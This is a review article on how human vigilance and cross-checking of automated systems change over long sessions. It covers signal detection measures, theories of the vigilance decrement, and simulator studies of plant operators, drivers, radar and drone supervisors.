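# How the monitoring of automation changes over long sessions: learning, routine and declining vigilance

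## What does it mean to monitor automation well for a long time?

Monitoring automation means watching a system that does a task by itself and stepping in when it goes wrong. Pilots do this with autopilots, and control-room operators do it with chemical plants and power stations. The person who once turned the valves now oversees a computer that turns them. Sheridan described this change in 1970 as a shift from active to supervisory control, according to the US National Research Council's chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Most such systems rarely fail, so the overseer may watch for hours and find nothing wrong. Psychologists have studied how this affects people since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth set out to explain why British radar observers were missing submarines.

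Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, simulated the job of a control room operator in a chemical plant. Reaction chambers appear on a screen one at a time. For each chamber, the automation displays a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it will take, such as lowering the temperature. The operator can accept this or cross-check it, which means checking what an automated system reports or proposes against the raw data. A full cross-check takes two clicks, because two readings define each possible state of a chamber. If the readings contradict the diagnosis, the operator clicks a button to take manual control. If the operator does nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappears and another soon follows. Meanwhile, the operator also has to order chemicals, which involves mental arithmetic, and change the fluid in two cooling vessels by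 working valves in the right order.

The operator has to watch the display and make the effort to cross-check it, even though the checks will almost always confirm what it already showed. An operator can do both and still miss a failure. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that managers often make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator also has to be able to take over, which is hard because manual skills fade without use and there may be little time to prepare. Operators who run a process by hand may come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it is doing, but someone who has to take over an automatic process in a hurry doesn't have that time.

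Bainbridge thought that in some plants nobody could monitor automation well. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. The simulated chambers are easier to monitor because two readings are enough to check the automation. For work of that kind, a fair standard is that the operator catches failures early enough to act and still keeps up with the rest of the job. An operator who cross-checks everything may catch failures in time but fall behind on other tasks.

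### Terms for what changes

Time on task is how long a person has been doing a task without a substantial break. The vigilance decrement is a fall in the detection of rare signals, or a slowing of responses to them, as time on task grows. Neither term implies a cause. Klein and Feltmate (2025) call the decline ubiquitous in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of some 75 years of research. Bainbridge's stronger claim, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, probably goes too far. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by Adams and his associates in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decrement. They still missed signals, so steady performance does not necessarily mean good monitoring.

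Fatigue is a loss of capacity that builds up with effort or lack of sleep and is repaired by rest. Boredom is the unpleasant state of having too little to do, or nothing that holds one's interest, and different work may be enough to relieve it. Bainbridge called monitoring "very boring but very responsible", and knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators switching the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people. It is only an anecdote, but it fits boredom better than fatigue, since tired people seldom volunteer for extra work.

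An operator's vigilance can decline even while they are wide awake. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) distinguish arousal, a general bodily readiness to react, from vigilance, the ability to monitor one's surroundings and detect rare but critical events. On their account, the vigilance decrement is a failure to keep attention on the thing being watched, and low arousal can make it worse.

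Routinisation is the change by which a practised sequence of actions becomes faster and needs less deliberate attention. It can help people sustain their performance. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports an experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which several hundred practice trials made a detection task automatic. Performance on that task then stayed stable through the session, and declined only in tasks that still took conscious effort. But people can also carry out a routine check without really looking, and to an observer this looks much like a skilled check. In *Designing a Better Error Trap*, an article on airline crews, Berman and Dismukes (2010) describe a pilot who scans the overhead panel as on many mornings before, takes in six switches and two rotary selectors at a glance, and answers "Set" when the checklist reaches pressurisation.

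Complacency is checking an automated system less than its failure risk warrants, usually after it has worked well for a time. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found that it occurs when people have several tasks and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention, so a complacent operator may be working hard on something else. One route to complacency is learned carelessness, in which people take fewer precautions because skipping them has so far had no bad result. Judging whether an operator is complacent requires an estimate of the failure risk as well as a count of the checks, which people who use the word often overlook. An operator who learns that a system fails once in a million cycles may be right to check it less.

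*Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) lists complacency, reduced vigilance and loss of situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what the system is doing) as separate difficulties that arose when automation turned people from performers into supervisors. One person can experience all of them in the same session, which is partly why researchers find them hard to tell apart.

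### What to measure, and over how long

Researchers can count how often people check, time how fast they check, or record how many failures they catch. One of these measures can improve while another gets worse. Suppose that an operator cross-checks eight of twelve chambers at the start of a session. Half an hour later, the operator cross-checks ten of twelve, in half the time per check, but overlooks one wrong reading in three, up from one in ten, which makes the plant less safe.

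Speed is the hardest of these to interpret. In classic vigilance experiments, where people wait for a rare signal and press a button, slower responses and missed signals tend to occur together, and Klein and Feltmate cite an early review that took both as signs of the same underlying change. But when a cross-check shortens from four seconds to two, the operator may have become more skilled or may have stopped reading the second number.

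Only the catch rate can show whether someone is monitoring well, but it is hard to measure because real failures are so rare. Experimenters therefore use planted failures, which are faults or targets inserted to test whether the monitor notices them. Bainbridge warned that if the rate of computer failure is artificially raised, the operator stops trusting the system. Too many planted failures therefore spoil the test, because an operator who distrusts the system is no longer doing the job the experimenter wanted to study.

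The length of the period matters as much as the choice of measure. Within a session, monitoring changes over minutes. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the typical decline ends 20 to 35 minutes after the start. Over a shift lasting hours, meals, breaks, handovers and the time of day can also affect monitoring. Over weeks or months, people learn the system, come to trust it or not, and lose skills they no longer use.

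Performance can change in opposite directions on these time scales. Klein and Feltmate recount that a participant at a 1961 symposium on vigilance reported more correct detections and fewer false ones with practice from one day to the next. Within a single watch, however, detection commonly declines. A person may therefore improve over a week while still getting worse during each day's watch. Applying a finding from one time scale to another requires further evidence.

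### Telling a weaker eye from a stricter standard

Even the catch rate can mislead, because a monitor who reports fewer faults may have become worse at seeing them or may want more evidence before reporting one. Researchers can use signal detection theory to distinguish between the two.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain it as follows. On every trial the observer has some inner impression of how much the thing looks like a signal. For our operator this might be a sense that a reading is off. Real faults produce stronger impressions on average, but impressions vary, so some faults look harmless and some normal states look odd. The observer answers "yes" whenever the impression exceeds a certain level. A "yes" to a real fault is a hit, and a "yes" to a normal state is a false alarm. Sensitivity, written d', is how well an observer tells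 signals from non-signals. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence an observer requires before reporting a signal. Both follow from the two rates:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(10%) is about −1.28. A d' of zero means the observer cannot tell faults from normal states. A c of zero means the observer favors neither answer, and a positive c means the observer is reluctant to say "yes".

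In an invented example, an observer reports 80% of the faults early in a session and raises a false alarm on 10% of the normal states. Then d' = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and c = −(0.84 − 1.28)/2 = 0.22. Late in the session, the observer reports 67% of the faults and raises false alarms on 5% of the normal states. Now d' = 0.44 + 1.64 = 2.08, and c = −(0.44 − 1.64)/2 = 0.60. The observer discriminates almost as well as before but needs more evidence to report a fault, so the hit rate has fallen by 13 percentage points.

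The same fall in hits could have come about in other ways, and the false alarms are what give them away:

| Invented case | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Late, with a stricter criterion | 67% | 5% | 2.08 | 0.60 |
| Late, with lower sensitivity and the same criterion | 67% | 19% | 1.32 | 0.22 |
| Late, looking away for one sixth of the time | 67% | 8% | 1.81 | 0.48 |

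Quality-control inspectors often detect fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the cause is usually a shift in response bias, measured by c, and remedies designed to correct bias would fail if the cause were instead a change in sensitivity. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that observers may adopt a stricter criterion because they are learning how rare the signals are, rather than through any fault of character.

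The last row of the table shows that d' and c can mislead when an observer sometimes looks away or daydreams. The observer produces neither hits nor false alarms during these lapses, so the formulas return a lower d' and a higher c, even though the observer in the example is exactly as good as before whenever he or she is looking. Klein and Feltmate count such inattention as a third possible cause of missed signals, and note that it is hard to distinguish from a drop in sensitivity combined with a stricter criterion.

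Small numbers are also a problem, because in many vigilance tasks people hardly ever raise a false alarm. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that a false alarm rate that starts near zero can hardly fall further, so a stricter criterion looks like lower sensitivity. If the rate is exactly zero, d' can't be calculated, because z(0) is minus infinity. A common fix is to replace the zero with one half divided by the number of non-signal trials. This gives 1% with 50 such trials and 0.1% with 500, and that difference alone raises d' by about 0.76. The formulas also assume that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, which Stanislaw and Todorov note can't be tested with yes-or-no answers alone. Small differences in d' between two studies of rare failures therefore deserve little weight.

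### Skill, tiredness or lack of concern

When checking changes over time, the monitor may be becoming more skilled, more tired or less concerned. Growing skill should make checks quicker while the catch rate holds steady or rises. Tiredness should slow people down and make the checks they still do less reliable. A monitor who is only less concerned should check less often, or need more evidence before reporting a fault, but should still be able to find one when looking for it. These are expectations rather than laws, and researchers can seldom tell which explanation is right from a single measure. Cymek and colleagues, for instance, found that cross-checks rose slightly over 48 minutes among people who worked alone, and suggested that this possibly reflected learning and routinisation. But the automation never failed during the session, so it is unknown whether the extra checks would have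 caught anything.

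## How does the detection of rare signals change during a session?

In a study published in 1948, Norman Mackworth used a clock to investigate the radar observers' problem. A thin hand moved around a plain white background in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. People watched it for two hours and reported the double jumps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the accuracy of their detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more gradually until the end. Klein and Feltmate recount that Mackworth also found that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, so people can apparently regain some of their lost accuracy quickly.

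### How early the decline starts, and what makes it steeper

Most of the decline in detection comes early. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that at least half of it occurs in the first 15 minutes. When Jerison asked observers to monitor three displays at once, their detection declined from the first signal. Detection drops within three minutes in a task described by Skinner and Giesbrecht, in which people watch a stream of images and respond when one stays on the screen for 1.12 seconds instead of the usual 0.8. These figures are group averages, however, and Hemmerich and colleagues note that individuals rarely follow the group's smooth curve.

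The event rate, or how often anything appears, signal or not, probably affects detection most. People detect fewer signals, and their detection declines more over time, when events come about every two seconds than when they come every ten or twelve. A fast rate usually also makes each event less likely to be a signal, but the effect remains when experimenters hold that likelihood constant. Irregular timing also reduces detection, because observers can no longer rest between events.

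Faint or brief signals are harder to keep detecting, and so are signals that could appear in several places. Observers who don't know where to look tend to favour the parts of the display where signals are most likely. According to Klein and Feltmate, however, Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view. Detection of a wrong reading that remains on a control panel should therefore decline less than detection of a double jump, which is over in a moment.

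Researchers have long thought that memory load steepens the decline as well. In a successive task, the observer compares each event with a standard held in memory, while in a simultaneous task everything needed for the judgement is on the screen. In *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018) compared the two with 57 students, who looked for particular combinations of coloured letters for 40 minutes. The researchers first adjusted the display time to each student's ability. The decline differed between the tasks only when the analysis imposed a deadline on responses. As time passed, memory load could make people respond too late, but it did not make them less able to identify the targets. Late responses matter in a job like the simulated chemical plant, where each chamber disappears after five seconds.

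### What declines

A fall in hits can reflect lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, or moments of inattention. Researchers have disagreed about how much each contributes since 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory reported that observers adopted a stricter criterion during a watch, while J. F. Mackworth and Taylor reported that observers' sensitivity fell.

Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile such results in 1979. His listeners heard a sound 15 or 30 times a minute during three 15-minute blocks. Some had to notice a tone hidden in a burst of noise. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder, which meant remembering its normal loudness. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, as they would if listeners became more reluctant to report a signal. Sensitivity fell only in the group that had to remember the normal loudness and heard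 30 sounds a minute.

A 1995 analysis then suggested that loss of sensitivity was common rather than exceptional. See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss in the great majority, including many simultaneous tasks. The average effect size was substantial, at 0.71. For some years this was the best evidence that people actually become worse at telling signals from non-signals.

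In 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that modern vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms to tell lower sensitivity from a stricter criterion. In their experiment, as described by Klein and Feltmate, people watched a series of words and responded to any that named a four-legged creature. For one group, all the other words named common objects. For a second group, some named creatures without four legs, which people were more likely to report by mistake. When the researchers analysed all the words together, both groups appeared to become stricter and less sensitive. When they compared only the four-legged creatures with the creatures without four legs, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity did not fall.

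In *A critical examination of the research and theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson, Besner, and Smilek*, Fraulini and colleagues (2017) objected to the three researchers' theory and methods. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and his co-authors ignored large parts of the literature. Fraulini and the same four colleagues later repeated the experiment. In *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, 2018), they gave the word task to 130 people in a laboratory and reproduced the original results when they used nonparametric and corrected measures of detection. The use of nonparametric measures is a slight problem, because simulations by McCarley and colleagues show that A', a popular nonparametric measure, falls when the criterion moves away from neutral, even if true sensitivity stays the same.

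Yes-or-no answers to a single kind of signal can't settle the matter. They yield only a hit rate and a false alarm rate, and there are more than two things to estimate. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, got round this by plotting how often people reported a signal against how strong it was. As Gyles, Yamani and McCarley explain in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, the plot is usually S-shaped, and each possible cause changes it differently:

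- A stricter criterion shifts the curve towards stronger signals.
- Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep.
- Lapses of attention lower its top, because a person whose mind is elsewhere misses even obvious signals. Someone who lapses on one trial in ten, and never guesses "yes" during a lapse, reports at most 90% of them.

McCarley and Yamani compared the curves of 99 young adults in the first and last blocks of a visual task and found all three changes.

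Later studies have found little evidence for the loss of sensitivity. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, 2021), an online replication, found decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of a stricter criterion, but only very weak evidence of lower sensitivity. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered replication, likewise attributed most of the decline to the criterion and lapses. The toughest test is *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a preprint in which 356 participants judged the distance between two small probes in visual noise 40 times a minute. The researchers chose these conditions to encourage a loss of sensitivity, but still found decisive evidence against one. They also reanalysed an earlier study and concluded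 that its apparent loss of sensitivity came from fitting the wrong model.

Most of this work comes from a small circle of collaborators, so agreement from elsewhere is useful. In a conference poster, *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026), participants had to judge every image as "short" or "long". Because they answered either way, the researchers could distinguish a "no" from a failure to respond. Over successive blocks of about five minutes, the criterion became stricter, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. Failures to respond became more common, but they did not account for the shift in criterion. A statistically non-significant result can't rule out a small loss of sensitivity, and answering on every trial is rather different from waiting for a rare fault.

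On present evidence, the stricter criterion probably explains most of the fall in detection, followed by lapses. Klein and Feltmate think sensitivity losses shouldn't be ruled out in every situation, and they are right that few tasks have been tested with the newer methods. But a claim that monitors gradually lose the ability to recognise a fault now needs evidence from a method that can exclude the other explanations.

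### Why people become stricter and less attentive

Craig proposed in 1978 that the criterion changes because people begin by overestimating how common the signals are, then adjust until they report about as many as actually occur. His analysis of 30 published studies supported this. Experimenters may create the overestimate themselves during training. In the study by Gartenberg and colleagues, one training trial in four contained a target, but only one in thirty did in the main session. An observer who learns this and reports fewer targets is adapting sensibly, but will also miss more of them. Craig's account is much less useful for explaining why attention lapses, which most of the other theories address.

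Resource depletion theory says that performance declines because watching for a rare signal is hard work and exhausts a limited mental supply that people can't easily replenish. The best evidence for this is that demanding tasks often produce steeper declines, and that sleep deprivation makes the decline worse, as Hemmerich and colleagues report. But nobody has established what the supply is. Some researchers have suggested glucose and the brain's reserves of glycogen, but there is little evidence that either causes the decline. It is also hard to see how a telephone call could refill the supply. And if exhaustion left people with less capacity to process each event, their sensitivity should fall, so the results of *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* count against the theory.

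Robertson, Manly and their colleagues suggested nearly the opposite in the late 1990s. They thought vigilance tasks are so repetitive that people stop making an effort and respond mindlessly. In support of this idea, people sometimes do better on an easy task when they also have a second one, and more varied or engaging tasks can improve performance. The main difficulty is that people who have just finished a vigil describe it as demanding and stressful, which would be odd if they had stopped trying.

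Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested the two explanations against each other in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*. Sixty-four students spent 50 minutes pretending to be quality inspectors in an electronics factory. Every three seconds a "part" flashed on the screen, a large dot with a smaller one on either side. One part in twenty was damaged, which meant that one of its small dots was too far out. Half of the students pressed a key for each damaged part. The others pressed it for each good part and did nothing for a damaged one, a version that Robertson's group had designed to make people respond by routine. If routine produces mindlessness, the second group should have found the job less taxing.

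Their ratings of mental workload were almost the same as the first group's, near the top of the scale and far above those of students who had sorted cards. Both groups also reported more distress than a normal sample, less engagement with the task, and growing worry about how well they were doing. Detection declined in both groups, but less among those who were supposed to be mindless. Grier and colleagues concluded that vigilance takes effort and that lapses into mindlessness do not explain the decline.

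The experiment refutes the idea that people make little effort during a vigil, but it is weaker evidence for depletion. Only 16 people in each group rated their workload, and they did so afterwards, so the ratings can't show what they were doing at the moment of a miss. A person's attention could drift repeatedly, and they could find it exhausting to keep bringing it back. The detection scores are also hard to compare, because in the routine version a student who failed to press for a damaged part got credit for detecting it, whatever the reason. That group wrongly rejected 15.8% of the good parts, against 3.0% in the other. Grier and colleagues attributed these errors to a conflict between pressing and holding back. Some could equally have been lapses, although the errors would then be expected to increase over the session if lapses became more frequent, and they did not reliably do so.

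Mind-wandering theories hold that attention drifts to the person's own thoughts. In Thomson, Besner and Smilek's 2015 version, people have as much mental capacity at the end of a task as at the start, but their minds wander by default, and the control that keeps capacity on the task weakens with time. People do report more off-task thoughts as a session goes on, and *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* (2024) links such thoughts to worsening performance. The theory fits the evidence on lapses well, but it does not really explain why control weakens, and Hemmerich and colleagues find its account rather abstract. The evidence on control is also mixed. One study found a small correlation between its decline and that of vigilance, while another found no decline in control. Klein and Feltmate also report much the same vigilance decline in jumping spiders as in humans.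 Daydreaming seems an unlikely explanation for the spiders' decline, though similar curves can have different causes.

Opportunity-cost models propose that the drift occurs because people unconsciously weigh the benefit of continuing against whatever else they could be doing, and the alternatives become more attractive the longer a dull task lasts. Even thinking about something else can be an alternative, and Grier's students could still do that after handing over their phones and watches. Rewards improve performance, as the models imply, but Hemmerich and colleagues note that they do so only briefly. If people were only weighing costs and benefits, one would expect a continuing reward to work for longer. The models are also difficult to test, because people can't report a calculation they don't know they are making, and a researcher can explain almost any change in performance by supposing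 that the opportunity costs changed.

These accounts are easier to combine than their advocates' experiments suggest. An observer may learn that signals are rare, see less point in watching, and start to think about other things. Lapses may also be very short. Gartenberg and colleagues favour a model in which processing stops for some tens of milliseconds at a time. A few such interruptions only slow a response, but many together can make a person miss the signal. Their eye-tracking data fitted this model, showing longer delays between looking at one letter and the next, especially in the later stages of each judgement.

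### Does practice remove the decline?

Practice can make detection automatic and stable, at least in the laboratory. The clearest case is an experiment by Fisk and Schneider, in which this took several hundred trials. Many operators will never see that many real failures, although a simulator could supply them. The failures would also have to resemble one another closely enough for operators to learn to recognize them automatically.

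Ordinary familiarity with a task does less to prevent the decline. Parasuraman's listeners had practised before their 45-minute session and still reported fewer signals as it went on. Feltmate, Hurst and Klein had each participant complete four full runs of a computerised attention test, and people still became more reluctant to report a signal with time on task. Measured sensitivity also fell slightly, from about 0.905 to 0.886 on the A' scale, where 1 is perfect. This may not be a real loss of sensitivity, since A' can fall when only the criterion for reporting a signal has changed.

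People who train with frequent signals later detect more signals than people who train with rare ones, whether signals in the test are frequent or rare, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*. This suggests that training can improve detection overall by changing what people expect. But the finding doesn't show that detection will stay constant through a long watch, and an operator trained on frequent faults may have to adjust more once faults become rare.

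### When there is no decline

Hemmerich and colleagues note in a 2025 review that performance does not always decline with time on task. In one study they describe, it declined under low and high mental load but not under intermediate load. Other researchers have not always replicated this result. If it is right, underload and overload are both problems, and a designer who adds to a job can make it easier or harder to sustain, depending on how demanding it already was.

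Tasks that depend on thinking more than on seeing give especially inconsistent results. In 1984, Warm and colleagues showed people pairs of digits. Detection fell over time when a signal was any pair differing by no more than one, but rose when the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14. Other researchers failed to reproduce the rise. Gyles and colleagues suspect that some of these tasks were unsuitable for signal detection analysis, because a person who can clearly see two digits will probably be sure whether they differ by one. Errors are then more likely to be slips or guesses.

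Their own experiment comes closer to what a control-room operator does. On each trial, people saw four three-digit readings and judged whether they came from a normal source or from one with a different average. Between the first and last four minutes, people's attention lapsed more often and they became less inclined to guess "signal" during lapses, but their estimates of the average became more precise. These changes were modest and partly cancelled out, so overall performance hardly changed.

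Hancock argues that laboratories produce the decline in detection by forcing people to watch something they have no reason to care about. The argument has some merit, because missing a double jump in a laboratory task has no consequences, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of mammogram readers whose sensitivity did not fall with time. But they also cite declines among people doing surveillance and military monitoring, and among drivers of automated cars, who became worse at detecting critical events even in realistic conditions.

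## Do people miss more automation failures the longer they watch?

In most simulator experiments, people miss more automation failures the longer they watch. How many more depends on what else they are doing and how easy the failures are to see. Watching for automation failures differs somewhat from watching for double jumps of Mackworth's clock hand, because people who oversee automation usually have other work as well. They may look at the automation less and less often and so miss its failures, even if they can still recognise them as well as before.

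### Failures among other work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that this happens. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a moving marker on target and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine failed to detect some malfunctions, and people had to catch those themselves.

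For some people, the automated routine detected a constant proportion of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the proportion alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at catching the malfunctions it failed to detect than people with the variable one.

This is a difference between groups, not a measured fall from a starting level, so part of it could reflect improvement among people whose routine kept changing. Ordinary tiredness can't easily explain it, because both groups worked for equally long. It also doesn't look like a sensible saving of effort, because some people with a constant routine had one that was constantly poor, and they had good reason to keep checking it. Perhaps people settled into a pattern of looking when the routine stayed the same, while those whose routine got worse at regular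 intervals were reminded each time that it could fail. Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of the field lists consistency, along with reliability and workload, among the factors that affect monitoring.

Workload mattered here. When people had only the monitoring to do, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability changed. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people who missed them while doing the other two tasks were probably looking elsewhere, or looking without taking in what they saw. The good performance of people who only monitored is weak evidence that monitoring holds up over time, because an easy detection task leaves little room for a decline to show.

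### One failure in half an hour

The automation in these experiments failed repeatedly, which few real systems do. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, therefore planted just one failure in a 30-minute session. Participants couldn't learn from earlier failures that the system was unreliable, which answers Bainbridge's objection to planted failures about as well as a short experiment can. One group had a simple monitoring task, a second only monitored a more complex display, and a third monitored the complex display while doing other tasks.

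In the simple group and the group with several tasks, more people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who only monitored the complex display caught it equally well in both periods.

The people with only the complex display watched for half an hour, as long as everyone else, and did not decline, so watching for that long is not enough by itself to cause a decline. Competing work is not necessary either, since the simple group declined without any. Perhaps the complex display on its own fell between too little work and too much, as in the study of mental load that Hemmerich and colleagues describe. But once the results are known, it is easy to say that the group without a decline had the right amount to do.

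The two declines may also have had different causes. People with the simple task may have lost focus because nothing held their attention, while those with several tasks may have become complacent, turning to the tasks that visibly needed action after seeing the automation work for 20 minutes.

These comparisons rest on little data, because a session with one failure yields only one hit or miss. Suppose 9 of 12 people catch an early failure and 5 of 12 other people catch a late one. Detection falls from 75% to 42%, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. A moderate decline among the people who only monitored the complex display could easily have gone unnoticed, so the lack of a decline in that group is less certain than the declines in the other two.

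### Drivers with nothing to do but watch

The driver of a partly automated car has a task similar to that of Molloy and Parasuraman's simple group. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver watches the road in case the car fails to detect a hazard. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton's *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) used a driving simulator to test whether drivers get worse at this during a drive. According to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), by the end of the drive people were catching 30% fewer hazards than when they set out, and their reactions had tended to slow.

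Researchers at Rice University and Texas Tech University, including Greenlee and DeLucia, followed this with a study of 60 drivers. They told the drivers not to worry about braking, accelerating or steering during a simulated 40-minute drive. The automated car could not detect vehicles that had stopped dangerously at intersections and were intruding into its lane, and the drivers' only task was to watch for them. Electronics360 reported that the drivers' accuracy fell by 7% to 21% during the drive. They also experienced high workload and stress, much like Grier's students in their imaginary electronics factory.

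Parasuraman's undistracted monitors detected failures very efficiently, but undistracted drivers did not, probably because the drivers' task was harder. They had to judge, in the time it took to approach and pass a stopped vehicle, whether it stuck out far enough to be dangerous. They had to do this at every intersection, although most were safe. Brief signals and frequent events both reduce detection in ordinary vigilance tasks.

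The driver also gets no sign that the automation has failed. In the chemical plant simulation that Cymek and colleagues used, the operator can check the automation's diagnosis against two readings. But a driver who sees a badly parked car can't check whether the automated car has detected it. The only safe policy is to watch as if there were no automation, which removes much of its benefit.

In Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), Greenlee concluded that drivers must stay alert, but "that is not happening, and gets worse as time passes". DeLucia was more cautious, saying the findings suggest that the difficulty of monitoring over time extends to automated cars. Her wording fits the evidence better because the study used a simulator. Participants can't be hurt in a simulated crash, so they may have less reason to keep watching than on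 a real road. On the other hand, a real driver may be distracted by a phone or passengers, and may drive for much longer than 40 minutes.

### Two hours at a time

Longer sessions show more clearly that some kinds of detection decline while others hold up. Schroeder, Touchstone and colleagues (1994), in *Maintaining Vigilance on a Simulated ATC Monitoring Task Across Repeated Sessions*, had 20 students monitor a simulated air traffic radar for two hours on each of three days, about a week apart. None of the students had any training in air traffic control. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, each with a label giving its altitude and speed, and 44 events occurred in every session:

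- In 32 of them, two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude, and the student had to notice this and then decide whether they were on course to collide.
- In four, an aircraft's altitude equipment failed and three Xs replaced the reading.
- In eight, a small green triangle appeared among green dots, representing an aircraft that the system was not tracking.

Only the Xs were strictly equipment failures. But watching for the pairs of aircraft resembles much real supervision, because a computer backed up the student. If the student did not respond within 26 seconds, an alarm sounded and the two aircraft flashed.

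On all three days, students missed more of these pairs in the final half hour than in any earlier one. Their detection of the Xs did not decline in this way. On the first day, the average time to notice the Xs fell from 12.2 seconds in the first half hour to 6.2 in the last, although it rose to 19.1 in between. Each of these averages is based on only one event per student. Three Xs stand out by themselves, whereas to find two aircraft at the same altitude, a student has to keep reading and comparing the labels without any prompt.

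Students improved from day to day, but not enough to remove the decline within each day. They missed fewer pairs on the second and third days than on the first, although this difference fell short of statistical significance. The difference was significant when the researchers analysed detection times and counted each miss as 26 seconds. Practice also helped more in the first hour than in the second, so practised students started better but then lost part of their advantage. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people only need to get used to the work. In 1963, Adams and his colleagues had similarly found that people who monitored 36 sources got worse within each session but better over nine days.

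Practice also helped more near the centre of the screen than in the corners. Students missed 12 of 160 triangles on the first day, 7 on the second and 8 on the third, and nearly all of this improvement was near the centre, where the average time to find a triangle fell from 19.0 seconds on the first day to 8.6 on the third. In the corners, students missed 8, 7 and 7, and the average time rose from 24.6 to 29.2 seconds. They may have learned where most triangles appeared and looked there more and at the edges less.

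Schroeder and his co-authors thought that lapses of attention, rather than general fatigue, caused the decline within sessions. Their best evidence is that students took no longer to find the pairs they did find. On the first day, they took an average of 13.31 seconds in the first hour and 13.28 in the second. If students had been slowing down generally, these times should have risen.

These detection times can't establish that lapses increased, because any pair a student hadn't found within 26 seconds counted as a miss and was left out of the average. Suppose a student is equally likely to spot a pair at every moment and would need 26.5 seconds on average if there were no alarm. The student then misses three pairs in eight and finds the others in 10.9 seconds on average. If the student slows down by about 40%, to 37.5 seconds, misses rise to four in eight, but the average for the pairs found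 rises only to 11.5 seconds. A substantial general slowing could therefore look almost exactly like an increase in lapses. The lapse explanation may still be right, since the later work on psychometric curves also supports it.

### Two hours with a fallible adviser

At the University of Central Florida, 131 psychology students supervised four simulated unmanned aircraft for two hours. The automation chose the routes and proposed answers to two kinds of image task, and the students had to confirm or correct each proposal before it timed out. In the easier task, they counted green diamonds among other shapes. In the harder one, they checked whether the automation had marked the enemy tanks for attack and not the friendly ones, which differed only slightly in dimensions and gun length. Each task had 60 images. For about half of the students, the automation was right 86.7% of the time, with about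 eight wrong proposals per task. For the rest, it was right 60% of the time, with about 24 wrong proposals per task.

Accuracy on the tanks declined most among students with the less reliable automation. Their accuracy was fairly stable for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered sharply in the final 15 minutes. Accuracy declined less among students with the more reliable automation. On the diamonds, both groups' accuracy was erratic in the first hour and mostly returned to about its starting level in the second.

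The late start is unusual, because most of the decline in laboratory vigilance tasks comes in the first half hour. The students had several other small jobs, such as answering messages and watching for unidentified aircraft, and the variety may have held their attention for a while. The recovery at the end was probably a last effort, since students could see on a map that the aircraft were nearing the end of their routes. If so, they could have done better all along, and a monitor's poor performance after an hour and a half does not necessarily show what that person could do in an emergency.

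On the tank task, students agreed with the automation less as time went on, especially when it was unreliable. The researchers had expected the opposite, that tired or bored supervisors would leave more to the machine. At first the students agreed with the automation more often than it was right. By the end they agreed less often than it was right, so they must have rejected some good advice, and their late errors were not all overlooked failures. After 45 minutes, they also let more images expire without dealing with them. The researchers suggested that evaluating the automation had become one more task, which students dropped as they tired. If so, a supervisor who pays less attention to automation can end up ignoring its advice as well as accepting it.

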